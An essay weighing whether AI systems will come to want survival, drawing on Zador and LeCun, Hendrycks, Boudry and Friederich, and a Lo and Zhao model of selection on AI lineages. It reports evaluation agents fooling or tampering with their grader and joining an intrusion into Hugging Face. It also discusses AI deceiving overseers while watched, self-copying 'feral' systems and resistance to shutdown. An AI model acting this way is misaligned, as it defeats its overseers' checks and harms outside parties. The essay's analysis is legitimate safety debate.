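Surviving is different from wanting to survive. A cactus survives without wanting anything, and a patient on a ventilator may badly want to live but be unable to without help. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun discuss the wanting in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They describe intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which supplies the means but not the goal. Organisms evolved intelligence because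 it helped them survive and reproduce, and even the simplest have instincts for both. AI systems did not evolve this way, so for them "intelligence and survival are decoupled".

Zador and LeCun also argue that people link intelligence with dominance because the two went together among our ancestors. If we had descended from elephants, we might link intelligence with cooperation instead. Female Asian elephants live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while males often fight over mates. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males fight over mates. These examples suggest that dominance depends on more than intelligence. But elephants and orangutans all feed themselves and avoid danger, so they are not examples of intelligence without a survival instinct. The theorem-proving systems are better candidates, though we know more about their abilities than about their goals, if they have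 any.

The argument gives good reason to think that an intelligent machine need not value its survival for its own sake. But it may still resist being switched off, because survival may help it achieve its goals. Zador and LeCun conclude that robots will remain under human command. Lo and Zhao describe a 2026 capability evaluation at OpenAI that makes this prediction look less reliable. Roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents needed neither a survival instinct nor their own supply of electricity to break in.

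### When selection would act on AI systems

Zador and LeCun's argument assumes that natural selection has not shaped AI systems. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that it will. AI systems meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they vary, designers copy some of their features into later systems, and companies keep the more successful ones. Hendrycks expects competition to favour selfish systems that seek power, much as natural selection has usually favoured selfish organisms.

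*The selfish machine*, by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, replies that Lewontin's conditions leave out who does the selecting. Dog breeders also work with variation and heredity, but they have produced many meek and obedient dogs by preventing aggressive ones from breeding. The paper calls a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop, copy and release. Developers also borrow ideas across product lines and redesign systems from scratch, whereas natural selection mostly works through small changes passed from parents to offspring.

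A domesticated animal or AI system can still be dangerous. Some breeders have wanted vicious dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing efficiently. But selection produces what the breeders want, which need not include any concern for survival. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly holds that people select AI for being useful, and that this is more likely to produce flattery than a desire to dominate. Domestication can also make an organism less able to look after itself. Silk moths, for example, can no longer fly after thousands of years in human care.

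Competition between companies could still produce results that nobody intended. Boudry and Friederich point out that competition made aviation safer, because passengers wanted safe flights, regulators set standards and an airline with a poor record could go bankrupt. They grant that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its designers understand it less well. But breeders did not understand genetics for most of history either. Although their ignorance led to accidents, such as poisonous potato varieties, it did not turn breeding into blind selection.

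A clever system might also behave well only while its breeders are watching. Boudry and Friederich answer that a system with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it has to explain. This answer is incomplete, since a system could also deceive people to protect some other goal. They acknowledge that their argument leaves open other routes to catastrophic deception, and they set aside the reasons instrumental convergence would give a system to seek survival.

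Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money, they would have "gone feral", like domestic animals that escape and choose their own mates. After many generations, selection could then favour systems that resisted being switched off. Boudry and Friederich add that very intelligent systems might instead direct their own evolution, so selection still would not be blind. The shift away from human control could also be gradual. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers systems that design their successors, and predicts that people will at first control reproduction by deciding which systems get computing power.

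Lo and Zhao examine what happens as people lose that control. AI systems that share a model and infrastructure can fail together, like two kidneys exposed to the same poison. For now, these systems rely largely on people to restore them. If people mainly restore the systems that have helped them, being helpful improves a system's chances of recovering from a failure.

Suppose a self-directed lineage of AI systems doubles in each normal period, but only a tenth of it survives a shared failure. A helpful lineage grows by 60 percent in a normal period because it spends some of its resources serving people, but those people restore 80 percent of it after a failure. Over three normal periods and one failure, the self-directed lineage shrinks to 2³ × 0.1 = 0.8 times its original size, while the helpful one grows to 1.6³ × 0.8, or about 3.3 times. If the self-directed lineage learned to restore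 80 percent of itself, it would grow to 6.4 times its original size, and helpfulness would be a disadvantage.

In Lo and Zhao's model, helpfulness also loses its advantage if people can't tell which systems have helped them, or if so many systems need restoring that each gets little help. The AI systems in the model don't reason about human welfare, and nobody has tested the model on real systems. Still, in the model, self-repair, rather than intelligence alone, could change which behaviour selection favours. In some circumstances, a system may also do more for its lineage by putting extra resources into usefulness or self-repair than into better reasoning.

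The comparison between organisms and designed minds establishes that:

- high cognitive ability can exist without self-maintenance, as long as somebody else provides the upkeep
- protection can be a better use of an agent's resources than a smarter plan, especially when a long project pays only at the end
- selection on AI systems favours different traits depending on who or what controls their copying.

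It does not establish that:

- reasoning is easy or unimportant because it evolved late
- robustness is generally a better investment than intelligence, which can itself reduce risk
- a machine without a survival instinct will never protect itself
- AI systems will always need people to maintain them.
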